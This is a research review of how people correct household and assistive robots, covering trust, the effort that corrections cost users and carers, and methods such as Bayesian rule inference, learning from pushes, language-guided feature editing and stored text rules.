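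People who like a robot may also keep trying to use it when their trust in it is low. One Winnipeg participant had to restart the robot four times in two days and still had seven conversations with it. Another, describing a fault, said she "just wanted to see, 'could I get it to work again'", and that the robot was too cute to condemn.

People also have to blame the robot before they will correct it. When something on Karotz didn't work, one woman's first thought was that she had done it wrong. One of the Japanese women, who had delusions that an animal was persecuting her, sometimes blamed the animal when RoBoHoN stopped talking. Someone who explains a failure in either of these ways has no reason to tell the robot it made a mistake, and may not trust it any less.

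People probably intervene most often when they trust a robot moderately. While the woman with the kitchen robot expects it to succeed nine times in ten, she goes out and stops none of its four failures. Once she expects six successes in ten, she stays at home and can stop all four. If she comes to expect only two, she may well leave the robot in the cupboard, where she has no failures to stop. A count of zero interventions could therefore come from someone who trusts the robot almost completely or hardly at all. This applies only to stopping failures as they happen, because she could still correct the robot afterwards by drawing a no-go zone when she came home and found it stuck.

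Testing this would require little data beyond what existing studies already collect. Feingold-Polak and colleagues recommend spending five minutes in each session on three key questions, so that researchers can follow changes without tiring people out. In a home, researchers could ask a person how many of the robot's next ten runs she expects to go well, and whether she thinks it would still be doing something next week if she told it today to stop. They could then compare her answers with the robot's actual success rate, a record of when she was at home, and a log of her corrections to see which kind of trust had changed and whether her corrections had changed with it. They would have to keep asking people who had stopped using the robot, since they are the most likely to have lost both kinds of trust.

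## Who does the correcting, and what it costs them

The woman with the kitchen robot stays at home because she no longer expects it to work unsupervised. If it works for 40 minutes and she stops it once, its log will record one button press but not the 40 minutes she spent within reach of the button.

Correcting a robot takes work before and after the correction, and people other than the user do much of that work. The evidence comes from a trial in Italian and Spanish homes, three years of observation in Canadian care homes, and two men with paralysis who each used a robot at home.

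### The parts of the work

Someone has to watch the robot, notice its mistakes, and tell or show it what to do instead. That person then has to check that the correction worked, and may have to repeat all of this after a software update or a change in the home.

Reducing one kind of effort often increases another. The Swiss man who ran his Roomba while he was at work didn't have to watch it, but he often came home to find it stuck. Drawing a no-go zone takes longer than pressing a stop button, but afterwards nobody has to stand at the study door to keep the robot out.

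Checking whether a correction worked is awkward because the next chance may be days away. If the woman tells her robot never to put the bread knife in the dishwasher, she won't find out whether it understood until the knife is next dirty, and she has to remember to look then.

Updates can create work even when the robot has done nothing wrong. Suppose the owner of a robot with weekly updates, like Memo, checked ten of her rules after each update, spending half a minute on each rule. That would take five minutes a week, or more than four hours a year, not counting time spent on corrections.

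### Measuring the effort

Researchers often measure workload with a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index). After a task, people rate how mentally and physically demanding it was, how rushed they felt, how hard they worked, how frustrated they were and how well they did. Researchers also time people and count their inputs, such as button presses or spoken commands.

These measures can disagree. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) found this in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* when they compared three ways of asking people how an assistive robot should behave. Ten adults with paralysis, none of whom had the robot at home, watched recordings of it fetching things in a kitchen, then gave their preferences for its speed, how close it came and how often it announced what it was doing.

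People took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average to fill in a questionnaire. Giving feedback in their own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds, but they rated it as less mentally and physically demanding. The third method involved 153 choices between pairs of settings. The researchers stopped it after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, when people had completed about 41 choices. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

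Counting inputs would also have been misleading. The shortest free answer was 4 words and the longest was 226, so measuring work by word count would make the longest more than 50 times as much work as the shortest. That would overstate the effort for someone who finds talking easy.

One participant rated free feedback as high in effort and frustration just after struggling through the paired choices. Shankar and colleagues treat this person as an outlier, and without that person's scores, free feedback also rates better than the questionnaire on both scales. But this may be the most informative of the ten participants for home robots, because people at home often correct a robot when something else has already worn them out.

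NASA-TLX scores are less useful over months because each one covers only the task the person has just finished. They leave out charging the robot, tidying up for it and staying home while it works, as well as the effort of anyone else who helped. People who have stopped using the robot don't give scores. Scores can also fall because a chore has become routine, even if it takes as long as ever. Time diaries would record more of this. Researchers could ask everyone in the household to keep one for a week every couple of months, including the time they spent staying near the robot. The Swiss Roomba study used something similar, though its diaries covered only cleaning.

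### When every command takes effort

For people with severe motor impairments, even a small correction can be slow or tiring. Yang and colleagues collected muscle signals from two people with quadriplegia, but only one, a 39-year-old man who had never operated such a robot, used the signal-reading sleeves to control one at home. After five days of trying things out, he spent seven days with a fixed setup. He drank from a cup with the robot's help every day that week, and he got about 33 seconds faster per day when he steered the robot without assistance.

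Much of his effort went into making himself understood. Training the software to recognise his gestures took about 30 minutes a day, including rests. A researcher decided when it needed retraining, usually because a sleeve had slipped or its contact with his skin had changed. One day, after a night without sleep, he seemed to miss several cues to gesture.

He also had to learn how the robot recognised objects. It once mistook a two-coloured cup for the lid he wanted, which contributed to that attempt taking 75 seconds longer than steering the robot himself. Later he asked for the "cup with lid" instead of the "cup", and made sure that objects were in the camera's view. The new wording was a better instruction, but keeping objects in view was a workaround, and a man who can't move his hands may need someone else to do it.

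Stopping the robot was easier. When it drove itself to another room, it moved only while he kept signalling "forward", so he could stop it with almost no effort by relaxing. But he had to keep up the gesture for the whole journey. The robot's physical stop button was on its head, where a researcher or carer could press it but he could not. A researcher stayed nearby throughout. At one point a steering error brought the arm into contact with his torso, without injuring him.

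A Swiss team made the opposite tradeoff with a four-legged robot with an arm, which it built for Samuel Kunz and described in *Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026). Kunz steers the robot with a mouth-operated joystick. He could also tell it to walk to an object by itself, which left him free to do something else, and he could cancel whatever it was doing with a button under his chin. He therefore had less to do while things went well, but he had to notice problems and react to them.

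Kunz had practised for about 40 hours, over eleven sessions, for Cybathlon 2024, a competition for assistive technology. At home, he steered the robot throughout two tasks, pouring a glass of water and plugging in his wheelchair, and all six attempts succeeded. In five other tasks, such as warming up food, the robot walked to the object on its own and he did the rest, and 13 of 15 attempts succeeded. In one failure, the robot misheard him and walked to the wrong object, and in the other it miscalculated where to go. The researchers point out that he could still have taken over and finished both tasks manually.

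| | Muscle-signal sleeves | Four-legged robot | Free feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 man, paralysed for 19 years | 1 man, an expert user | 10 adults with paralysis |
| Setting | His home, 12 days | His home, 7 tasks, 3 attempts at each | Recorded videos |
| Preparation | About 30 minutes of software training a day | About 40 hours of practice | An interview about their needs |
| Result | 11 tasks, taking 2 to 13 minutes each | 19 of 21 attempts succeeded | Preferences given in about 6 minutes |
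| Reported workload | Fell during the second week | Mental demand of 4 out of 7 when steering throughout, 2 or 3 when the robot walked by itself | Less mentally demanding than the questionnaire or the paired choices |

Kunz's lower ratings for the second set of tasks were probably partly due to the robot's walking, but some of those tasks were also easier. His frustration rose slightly, and the researchers noticed that he had to repeat himself when the robot misheard him. He also gave his ratings aloud to the lead researcher, which may have made him kinder.

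His ratings also show how a success rate can leave out corrections. He fetched a drink successfully all three times, but rated his own errors at 3 on a scale where 1 meant none. Presumably he made mistakes and corrected them along the way. For someone who steers with his mouth, those corrections are a large part of the effort.

### Work that passes to carers and technicians

In longer trials, the people who support a robot can do as much of the correcting as its user. *Integrating Social Assistive Robots, IoT, Virtual Communities and Smart Objects* (Luperto, Monroy and colleagues, 2022) reports on MoveCare, a trial with 25 people aged 65 or over who lived alone in Italy or Spain. Twenty-four completed it. All had home sensors and a set of games, exercises and health checks for at least ten weeks, but only 13 of the 24 also had the robot, Giraff-X, a wheeled machine 1.7 metres tall. The trial's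 total of more than 300 weeks of use therefore includes homes without a robot.

Setting up each home took a computer scientist and a clinician about half a day. They drove the robot around to make a map and marked the rooms on it. Each resident had two training sessions of one to two hours. When something went wrong later, residents contacted the clinician first. Problems then went to a local technician and, if necessary, to a university team that could inspect the system remotely.

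The residents had little to do. If the robot's path was blocked, it asked them to move it back to its charger or call a technician. They did so without complaining, and some were happy to help. Their attitude seems similar to that of the Roomba owners who didn't mind picking things up off the floor, but the researchers had avoided much of the tidying and rearranging by admitting only homes without stairs, rugs or pets.

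Even so, people with the robot rated the whole system less usable, with a median score of 57.5 out of 100 compared with 72.5 for people without it. The researchers treat 68 as the pass mark. Some of the gap may have been there from the start, because several people had agreed to take part only if they didn't get a robot. The one person who dropped out felt that the system wasn't working properly. The researchers traced this to the home's unreliable network, a problem the resident could hardly have fixed by talking to the robot.

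The developers made one of the most useful corrections themselves. In the first round of the trial, the robot sometimes moved at night, trying to get back onto its charger after something had knocked it off. Before the second round, the team barred it from moving at night except in an emergency, so later residents didn't have to ask for this constraint. The constraint would presumably have frustrated a resident who wanted help finding her glasses at night.

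Luperto, Romeo and Monroy, in *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots*, describe the same kind of exchange between residents, carers and technicians in a 130-week study with robots in ten older adults' apartments. They present this feedback as the way to keep the robots running. Because residents in both studies had this support, neither study shows how they would cope with such a robot on their own.

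Care staff do similar work, often without anyone counting it. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) draws on three years of observation and interviews in five Canadian care homes, which had 20 robots between them. Each robot was a screen on wheels that relatives could steer from elsewhere to visit a resident with dementia. Staff didn't need to join the calls, but they had to charge the robots and put them back in position. Clutter and closed doors could block the robots' way. Some homes were already short of staff and worried about the extra work. Relatives could find the visits easy because staff did this work for them.

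The same paper covers an American project in which 33 older adults, carers and service providers watched a demonstration of the Labrador Retriever and then answered a five-to-ten-minute survey. The robot carries things around the home between programmed stops. Nobody lived with it, so the results are expectations rather than experience. Participants noted that somebody would still have to prepare items and load them. Hung and colleagues add that users or carers would need to program the robot's schedule and troubleshoot it, while the developers would have to help set its routes. If a resident moved her armchair, she might have to wait for the company to move the stop beside it.

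In most of these projects, carers look after a robot that somebody else has programmed. Moorman and colleagues want carers to teach the robot themselves. Their participants will include nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours of older adults. One group will visit the test home three times, starting with a training session, and the other will skip the training and visit twice. After teaching a skill, carers can watch the robot perform it, either physically or in augmented reality, so they won't have to wait days to check what it learned. They will also get comments from a language model on how they have divided a task into skills.

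The August 2026 plan takes account of the time people spend and the number of demonstrations they give, so the results should show whether training saves effort later. But the older adults won't do the teaching. A carer may think a cup belongs on the high shelf, but the study isn't designed to check whether the person who drinks from it can reach it.

### Correction from a distance

The idea of passing a robot's problems to remote helpers is at least a decade old. Mast, Burmester and colleagues (2015) described a system in which relatives would help a robot first, and professional operators with wider access would deal with the harder problems.

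1X plans to let NEO's owners book a company expert to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know, which also helps it learn, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that the company has not specified which functions will still need human help at launch. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid* mentions a Wall Street Journal test in which people operated the robot remotely for most chores.

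Under this arrangement, the owner would no longer have to show the robot how to do tasks, and she would spend much less time watching it. But she would have to manage other things, which Particle.news lists as scheduled sessions, no-go zones, blurring of the camera image and approval before an operator takes over. She would also still have to notice when the result was wrong, since an operator who folds towels well may not know that hers have to fit a narrow shelf.

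An operator's corrections give a learning system plentiful, precise data, because the operator moves the robot's arms through the whole task. But they show how the operator would do it. If one operator folds towels for a hundred households, the robot could easily learn that person's habits as if they were everyone's wishes. Operators may also fix faults before the owner sees them. The owner would then make fewer corrections even though the robot was no better at working alone.

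The owner gives up some privacy for this, a concern Mielnik also raises. Remote help also doesn't remove the work in the home. The Canadian relatives could steer a robot from anywhere, but only if somebody there had charged it and left the door open.

It is still unclear whether any customer has a NEO at home. Компьютерра announced in an October headline that humanoids had finally arrived in people's flats, but 1X itself only offers the robot for pre-order, "with first orders shipping to consumer homes in 2026". That wording doesn't establish that anyone has received one. If 1X keeps to the end-of-year schedule that Mielnik reported, nobody outside the company can yet have spent months correcting a NEO.

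### Whose correction counts

When several people can correct a robot, they may want different things. The MoveCare robot had a rule for one such case. If it detected a possible call for help, it went to the resident and asked whether she needed any. If she said no, it did nothing more. If she said yes or didn't answer, the system phoned her carer, who could then drive the robot around the apartment and talk to her over video. Calling the carer when she doesn't answer seems sensible, since she may have fallen. But the trial never tested the rule in a real disagreement, because nobody needed help. Some residents tried it for fun and told the robot "no thank you".

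Residents had less say over the reminders. Clinicians decided how often people should do their exercises and health checks, and approved the rules for when the system could interrupt them. Residents could turn everything off with a master switch, including the monitoring. This lets them reject a system they don't want, but it is a drastic way to stop an unwanted reminder. A carer may have good reasons for overruling a resident whose memory is unreliable.

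In the Canadian care homes, the disputes involved people who had never asked for a robot. Hung and colleagues found that the rules differed from home to home. Some homes let relatives steer a robot through the corridors alongside a resident, while others worried about privacy because its camera might show other residents. Care homes have managers who can make such rules, but a family may not realize it needs one until a visiting relative objects to the camera.

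The household studies mention arguments between parents and children only in passing, as when Susan told her daughter to hold off giving Alexa a command. Suppose a child sends a robot to fetch biscuits and a parent sends it back. If the robot obeys the latest command, whoever speaks last gets their way. Learning from the number of commands would instead favor the more persistent person, and young children can be very persistent.

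Counting corrections is especially unfair when they take some people more effort than others. Suppose a paralysed resident needs a minute to correct the robot, her carer needs five seconds, and each is willing to spend five minutes a week correcting it. The resident will make 5 corrections and the carer 60. A robot that weighted every correction equally would treat the carer's wishes as 12 times as important as those of the person it is there to help. Learning each person's preferences separately, as Cobot did, would help. People in a home may also need different permissions, so that a carer can change the medicine schedule but not decide who comes into the bedroom.

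Guests would fare worst with a robot that changes its behavior only after repeated corrections. A dinner guest who asks the robot to stop pointing its camera at her will probably ask only once, and she may never visit again, so a robot that waited for more evidence would ignore her. If the robot did obey, her request should lapse when she goes home. Otherwise the residents would have to notice the next morning that the robot was still facing the wall.

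## How a correction becomes a constraint

A robot can know to turn its camera back from the wall after a guest leaves only if it has inferred what the person who corrected it objected to and how long that objection should last. Researchers have built several methods for this kind of inference, but have tested them only in short laboratory sessions, on tabletop robot arms and in simulated households.

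### Seven steps

Suppose the resident who works from home says "not in there" as her vacuum robot drives into the study on a Tuesday morning. The robot has to detect that she was correcting it and not talking to the dog. Then it has to identify what she objected to, which may have been entering the room, making a noise or dragging a sock. It has to infer a rule that explains the objection, and decide when, where and for whom the rule holds. It has to store the rule so that a restart doesn't erase it, and apply it on Thursday, when nobody is there to repeat it. If she later asks it to clean the whole flat, it has to decide which instruction takes priority.

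Mistakes add up over so many steps. If each step went right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 70 per cent of corrections would end up as the right rule in the right place.

### The standard model

Most methods treat the inference as a problem of probability. The robot holds several hypotheses about what the person wants, and each hypothesis h has a starting probability P(h), its *prior*. When a correction c arrives, the robot updates its belief in each one:

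P(h | c) ∝ P(c | h) × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". P(c | h), the *likelihood*, is the chance that she would make this correction if h were true. P(h | c), the *posterior*, is the robot's belief in h afterwards. The likelihood comes from a simple model of how people choose:

P(c | h) ∝ exp(b × U(c, h))

U is how much the correction helps if h is true, and b is how reliably people choose the useful correction. If b is zero, people correct at random and the robot learns nothing from them. As b grows, the modeled person comes closer to always making the most useful correction. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes this formula as the default model of imperfect choice in reinforcement learning. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) defends it as a way to model someone who settles for an option that is good enough, without assuming anything else about how she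 chooses.

After Tuesday's "not in there", the robot might consider three rules. On a quiet Saturday, with no work and no calls, it drives into the study and she objects again:

| Rule she may have in mind | Belief after Tuesday | Chance that she would object on Saturday | Product | Belief after Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the study | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Not in working hours | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.14 |
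| Not during calls | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.18, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. One correction at an informative time has made the rule that was the least likely of the three clearly the most likely.

The scope follows from the same numbers. Before Saturday, the robot estimated a 0.7 probability that she wanted it out during working hours even when she wasn't on a call, because two of the rules covered that case. For a quiet Saturday, the probability was only 0.2. Afterwards, the probabilities rose to 0.92 for working hours without a call and 0.78 for a quiet Saturday.

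The result depends heavily on b. If she can only object or say nothing, halving b while keeping U fixed changes the likelihoods from 0.7 and 0.05 to about 0.60 and 0.19, and the belief in "never" reaches only 0.45. A robot that underestimates how carefully she corrects it will therefore need several more Saturdays.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the model treats people's departures from the best choice as random noise, not as a consistent bias. That assumption is doubtful in the home. In the experiment with coloured shapes, people needlessly corrected the competent robot far more often than the incompetent one. No single value of b describes the corrections in both cases, and a robot that improves over several months would move from the incompetent case to the competent one.

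The robot also can't learn a rule that isn't on its list. Perhaps the resident doesn't mind the study being cleaned but dislikes having the robot around her feet, and she was in the study on both days. If the robot had given this fourth rule a prior of 0.2, scaled the others down to make room, and assumed a 0.7 chance of an objection on Saturday, it would have ended with a belief of 0.39 in "never" and 0.49 in "not while she is in the room". Without the fourth rule, it would confidently learn the wrong one. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes an earlier partial remedy, which gives a correction less weight when the robot's current hypotheses explain it poorly. That wouldn't help here, because "never" explains both objections well.

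### Why a large penalty is not a constraint

Most of these methods store what they learn as a preference. The robot scores each possible plan by adding and subtracting points for what it estimates the person cares about. If cleaning a dirty study carpet earns 6 points and entering the study loses 5, the robot goes in. Raising the penalty to 50 keeps it out unless a task there is worth more than 50 points. A constraint instead removes every plan that enters the study before the scoring starts.

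Uncertainty about a rule can turn a constraint back into a preference. Suppose a robot is 78 per cent sure that it must not enter a room, and the penalty for breaking that rule is 10 points. If it multiplies the two, the expected penalty is 7.8 points, so it will enter to clean a carpet worth 8. To avoid this, somebody has to choose a probability above which the robot treats a rule as binding.

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, compared the two approaches directly. A person says something like "Don't drive over the rug". A vision-language model, which relates words to images, draws a box around the rug in the robot's camera view. The software projects the box onto the floor as a forbidden area, then calculates every position from which the robot could no longer avoid that area. A *safety filter* takes over the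 steering only when the robot is about to enter one of those positions.

In two simulated homes, a robot whose route planner only put a high penalty on the forbidden area collided with something in one home and drove over the rug in the other. With the filter, it stayed out of the forbidden area in both homes, but it took less efficient routes, and the filter was in control for 24 per cent of one trip and 62 per cent of the other. Updating the filter took three seconds in one test, and when the command came too late, the robot couldn't avoid the area completely.

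The wording determined how much floor the robot lost. For "floormat and weights", the forbidden area was 0.83 times its true size, but for "exercise station" it was about four times too large and covered most of the room. The method also only adds forbidden areas. Santos and colleagues use a coffee spill as one of their examples, but their update rule has no step to reopen the floor after someone mops it.

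### Learning from pushes

A push has no wording to interpret, so the robot has to work out its meaning from how it changes the motion. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, developed one of the standard methods for a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm scores its path on *features*, which are measurable properties such as the path's length, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's tilt. Each feature has a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wanted, then updates every weight:

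new weight = old weight + a × (feature on the wanted path − feature on the robot's path)

Here a is the learning rate. The arm replans the rest of its movement with the new weights, so a push early in the task can change everything after it.

Suppose a is 0.5 and someone pushes the cup down, which raises the "close to the table" feature by 0.4. Her hand also tips the cup slightly, raising "tilt" by 0.1. The weight on "close to the table" rises by 0.2 and the weight on "tilt" by 0.05, so the robot also learns a slight preference for tilting the cup, which she didn't mean to teach it. Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*. They address it by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most.

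Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tested the basic method. They saw the desired movement beforehand and then pushed the arm towards it. The learning arm needed less force and less time from them than an arm that gave way to a push and then returned to its old path. They rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other arm. But they didn't find it more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode".

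A second study, with 12 people, compared updating all the weights at once with updating one at a time. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the one-at-a-time method learned better. When only the height was wrong, it better preserved the correct angle but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. That need is easy to overlook in a 15-second task, but at home someone might notice the tilted cup a week later and not know which push had caused it.

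Updating a single feature doesn't help if the robot picks the wrong one. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) explain that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They propose that the robot repeat the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Since only the objects have moved, their positions must be what made the original motion unacceptable.

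Ngui and colleagues tried this with a laptop that the robot needed to avoid and, beside it, a cup that it didn't. None of their models learned from pushes to avoid the laptop. They all learned instead to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had first stood. One model did learn a rule close to the right one from moved objects. The researchers generated these corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study. Learning from moved objects suits homes well, because people already move things out of their robots' way. If a robot could see the single man in Switzerland lift his coffee table onto the sofa, it could treat his workaround as a correction, though it would still have to rule out that he was only making space to exercise.

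People also repeat themselves, and simple versions of the model count each repetition as fresh evidence. If the resident says "not in there" twice in ten seconds on Saturday, treating the two as independent raises the robot's belief in "never" from 0.78 to 0.98, although she has told it nothing new. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that interprets a series of pushes together instead. The family's five attempts to start one quiz on Alexa would also need to be interpreted together.

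### FLEX: editing what the robot pays attention to

Words can name the laptop, which a push can't. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026), uses language to decide which features matter and demonstrations to decide how much they matter. After each typed correction, a language model makes up to three kinds of edit to the robot's list of features:

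- ADD puts in a missing feature. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot starts measuring its distance from the laptop.
- GENERALIZE widens a feature that is too specific, for example from the laptop to all electronic devices.
- MASK removes a feature that doesn't matter, such as the distance to a bowl.

The system should determine relevance only once the features are in their final form, because a new feature may first need widening. The language model also writes the code that measures each new feature.

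The researchers first tested FLEX on seven simulated navigation problems, each needing a different combination of edits. They scored the results from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored at least 0.91 on every problem. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them from a long list scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once produced scores between 0.64 and 0.99.

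They then designed a sequence of five corrections. A person first tells a robot carrying coffee to go near a bowl, wrongly thinking that the bowl matters. She then tells it not to spill on her laptop, and later to ignore the bowl. In the fourth scene her phone overlaps the laptop, so the robot avoids both, and she says "Good, don't spill on my laptop." But the robot has no feature for the phone, so when the laptop is gone in the fifth scene, it no longer avoids the phone and she has to correct it again. A rule that leaves out the phone can go unnoticed for months if the phone and laptop stay together.

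In the user study, twelve people each spent an hour comparing the simulated robot's path with a goal path and typing corrections. The researchers had set the preferences in advance, so participants were describing a difference on a screen rather than something that bothered them. They rated FLEX higher than the adding-only and removing-only methods for understanding what they wanted. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended preferences there too. These results are good evidence that FLEX can handle ordinary people's wording, but they don't show that people at home would explain themselves as fully.

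FLEX relies on a language model's common sense to broaden rules, which the researchers say works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Someone who wants the robot off one rug because the dog sleeps there could find it avoiding every rug. FLEX also ignores degree, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect if the laptop is already on the list of things to avoid. It still learns a set of weights, so the robot could carry the coffee over the laptop if the shortcut were attractive enough.

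Small error rates matter more over months. In separate tests, the MASK step made the wrong edit in 4 of 105 trials. At that rate, a household that made two corrections a week would have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one wrong edit within six months. FLEX ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and would probably do better with a newer one.

### Rules kept as text

The simplest way to store a correction is to write it down. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that uses a language model to condense people's corrections into written notes, then looks up notes that resemble the current task in wording or appearance. In the first round, the robot needed half as many corrections as one whose language model wrote its code directly, and after two rounds it needed few or none.

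In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm a written profile of each user. A language model reads the profile whenever that user makes a request, and is instructed to save lasting preferences but keep temporary ones within the current conversation. To test this, the researchers told the robot how a user liked sandwiches, restarted it and asked only for a sandwich. It chose correctly in all 24 steps. After they revised the user's diet in another conversation, it was right in 20 of 24, which suggests that changing a stored preference was harder than remembering one.

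A text rule can act as a constraint. In one run, the robot's notes recorded that the user was vegetarian and that a carrot was under a lid. The robot lifted the lid, found meat, corrected its notes and declined to serve anything. The rule held because the language model read and applied it, but nothing in the system guaranteed this the way a safety filter guarantees that a robot stays off a rug.

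Current models follow a rule fairly reliably when someone states it clearly. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models as the controllers of a household robot in 750 simulated episodes, one set of which covered a family's customs at the Korean Lunar New Year. To check that the models were following the stated rules and not their own habits, the researchers reversed some of the rules, so that the robot had to serve children before elders. Of 57 passes under the original rules, 56 remained passes under the reversed ones.

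The best models passed 87 per cent of the family-customs episodes. In the hardest set, several people had competing requests or different knowledge, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77 per cent. Across all the episodes, GPT-4o passed 24 per cent and GPT-6 Astra passed 84 per cent, which supports the guess that FLEX would improve with a newer model. But Kim and colleagues gave the models the rules and a history of correct robot behaviour, so a robot that had to work out the rules from its own mistakes could do much worse.

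Some systems have a built-in assumption about how broadly a rule should apply. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a robot that stores each rule as a trigger and an action, and revises the rules daily using video and feedback. If a person does a task herself when the robot had a rule for it, the language model has instructions to assume that the trigger was probably too strict. The robot could therefore start making tea more often for someone who makes her own because she enjoys it.

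The methods also differ in how easily a person can take a correction back:

| Method | What the robot stores | Is it binding? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | Weights on known features | No | Push the other way |
| FLEX | A list of features, and their weights | No | Type another correction |
| Spoken no-go zone with a filter | An area of floor | Yes, if the software marked the right area | No published way |
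| Text rules | Sentences | Only if the language model applies them | Say so, and the system edits the entry |

### Forgetting the reason

A neural network that trains on new tasks can lose its ability to do old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Text rules avoid this because the model doesn't change, but they have a similar problem when a language model keeps rewriting them.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without notes, and had it repeatedly update a set of written lessons. Using those lessons, it then solved only about 54 per cent of the same puzzles. In rewriting the lessons, the model had merged unrelated problems, dropped the conditions under which some lessons applied, and fitted others too closely to particular examples.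 Keeping the original records worked about as well as the summarising methods the researchers tested. More capable models still got worse eventually.

In a similar case, Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, had a robot look for objects in a simulated home while one resident fell ill, recovered and fell ill again. During the illness, a glass might move from the kitchen to a bedside table. Robots that kept only written summaries looked in the right room first about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a robot whose language model could read the full history of sightings. A robot with no language model, using only a list of the rooms where each object had been, most recent first, was right 82 per cent of the time.

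The summaries lost the reason for the change. A week after the resident recovered, the robots had 426 notes placing objects where they had gone during the illness, and none recorded that anyone had been ill. Most gave a time of day or "always". When the researchers told one system the cause, a later update deleted it in seven of eight runs. On the first day of the second illness, accuracy for the affected objects fell by 48 points with one kind of summary, almost as much as the first time, when it fell by 51. With the simple list, it fell by 31 points, compared with 59 the first time. Only three households went through both illnesses, so these figures are rough.

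Nobody in that study corrected the robot, but a correction could easily lose its reason in the same way. "Not in there, I'm on the phone" might become "avoid the home office at 10 a.m." The robot would then interrupt the speaker's calls in the afternoon and leave the carpet dirty on mornings when she was out.

### Changed minds and clashing rules

People also stop needing a rule without announcing it. If the resident mentions that she has taken a job in an office, she probably no longer needs the rule "not in working hours", but she hasn't withdrawn it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 test cases of this kind, such as a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best system tested answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly. Models often found the new information but didn't act on it, and accepted questions that assumed the old situation. The study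 dates from May and tested models such as GPT-5.4, so newer ones may do better.

The probability model also handles change poorly. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that what people want can vary from day to day, but their model holds it fixed during a task. That is reasonable for a few seconds of handling a cup, but much less so for a year with a vacuum robot. One fix is to let old beliefs fade. Suppose that each month the robot keeps 90 per cent of its current belief and takes the other 10 per cent from its original prior. Its belief in "never enter the study" would drift from 0.78 to about 0.51 after six months without a correction. This helps if she has changed her mind, but otherwise the robot becomes less certain of a rule that she thinks she settled in the spring.

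When an old rule does turn out to be wrong, the robot has to decide how many of its other notes to distrust. Suppose its notes allow it into the study at weekends, but she objects when it drives in. It could distrust only that note, or every note from before her new job. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that chooses between these responses case by case. On question-answering tests, it did better than always choosing either one in all 30 settings. It wasn't tested on robots, where the consequences of the two responses are less even. For example, distrusting every note could mean asking her about the whole flat again.

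Rules from the same person can also conflict. Suppose a woman tells her robot in March never to enter the study, and in June to clean everywhere because her parents are coming. If the robot follows the newest instruction, it permanently loses the March rule. If it follows the more specific one, her parents see a dirty study. She most likely wants an exception for one day, but only her remark about her parents indicates this. A robot that stored the June instruction as "clean all rooms" no longer has that remark, while one that kept her exact words and the date can infer that the exception ended when her parents went home.

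## What a robot may conclude when nobody corrects it

Most of what a household robot does gets no response. If a vacuum robot cleans for 40 minutes and chooses a direction once a second, it makes 2,400 choices, and the resident may object to only one. Engineers would like the robot to learn from the other 2,399 as well. But the resident may have said nothing about them because she was happy with them, or because she was out, busy or tired of complaining.

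The methods for interpreting silence come from simulations and short supervised sessions. The evidence from homes is one small trial among Amazon employees.

### Good enough not to stop

In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) treat a lack of correction as a sign that the robot's behaviour was good enough. A supervisor watches the robot and takes over only when it does something she finds unacceptable. The software scores how bad each possible action is in a given situation, and adjusts the scores to meet three conditions. Actions that the supervisor let pass must score below a threshold, and actions just before a takeover must score above it. While she is steering, her own action must score lower than the alternatives. The robot then picks the action with the lowest score.

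The actions a person lets pass matter because when people take over, they mostly show the robot how to get out of trouble. A vacuum robot that learned only from being steered out of the study could become very good at leaving the room but still keep driving into it.

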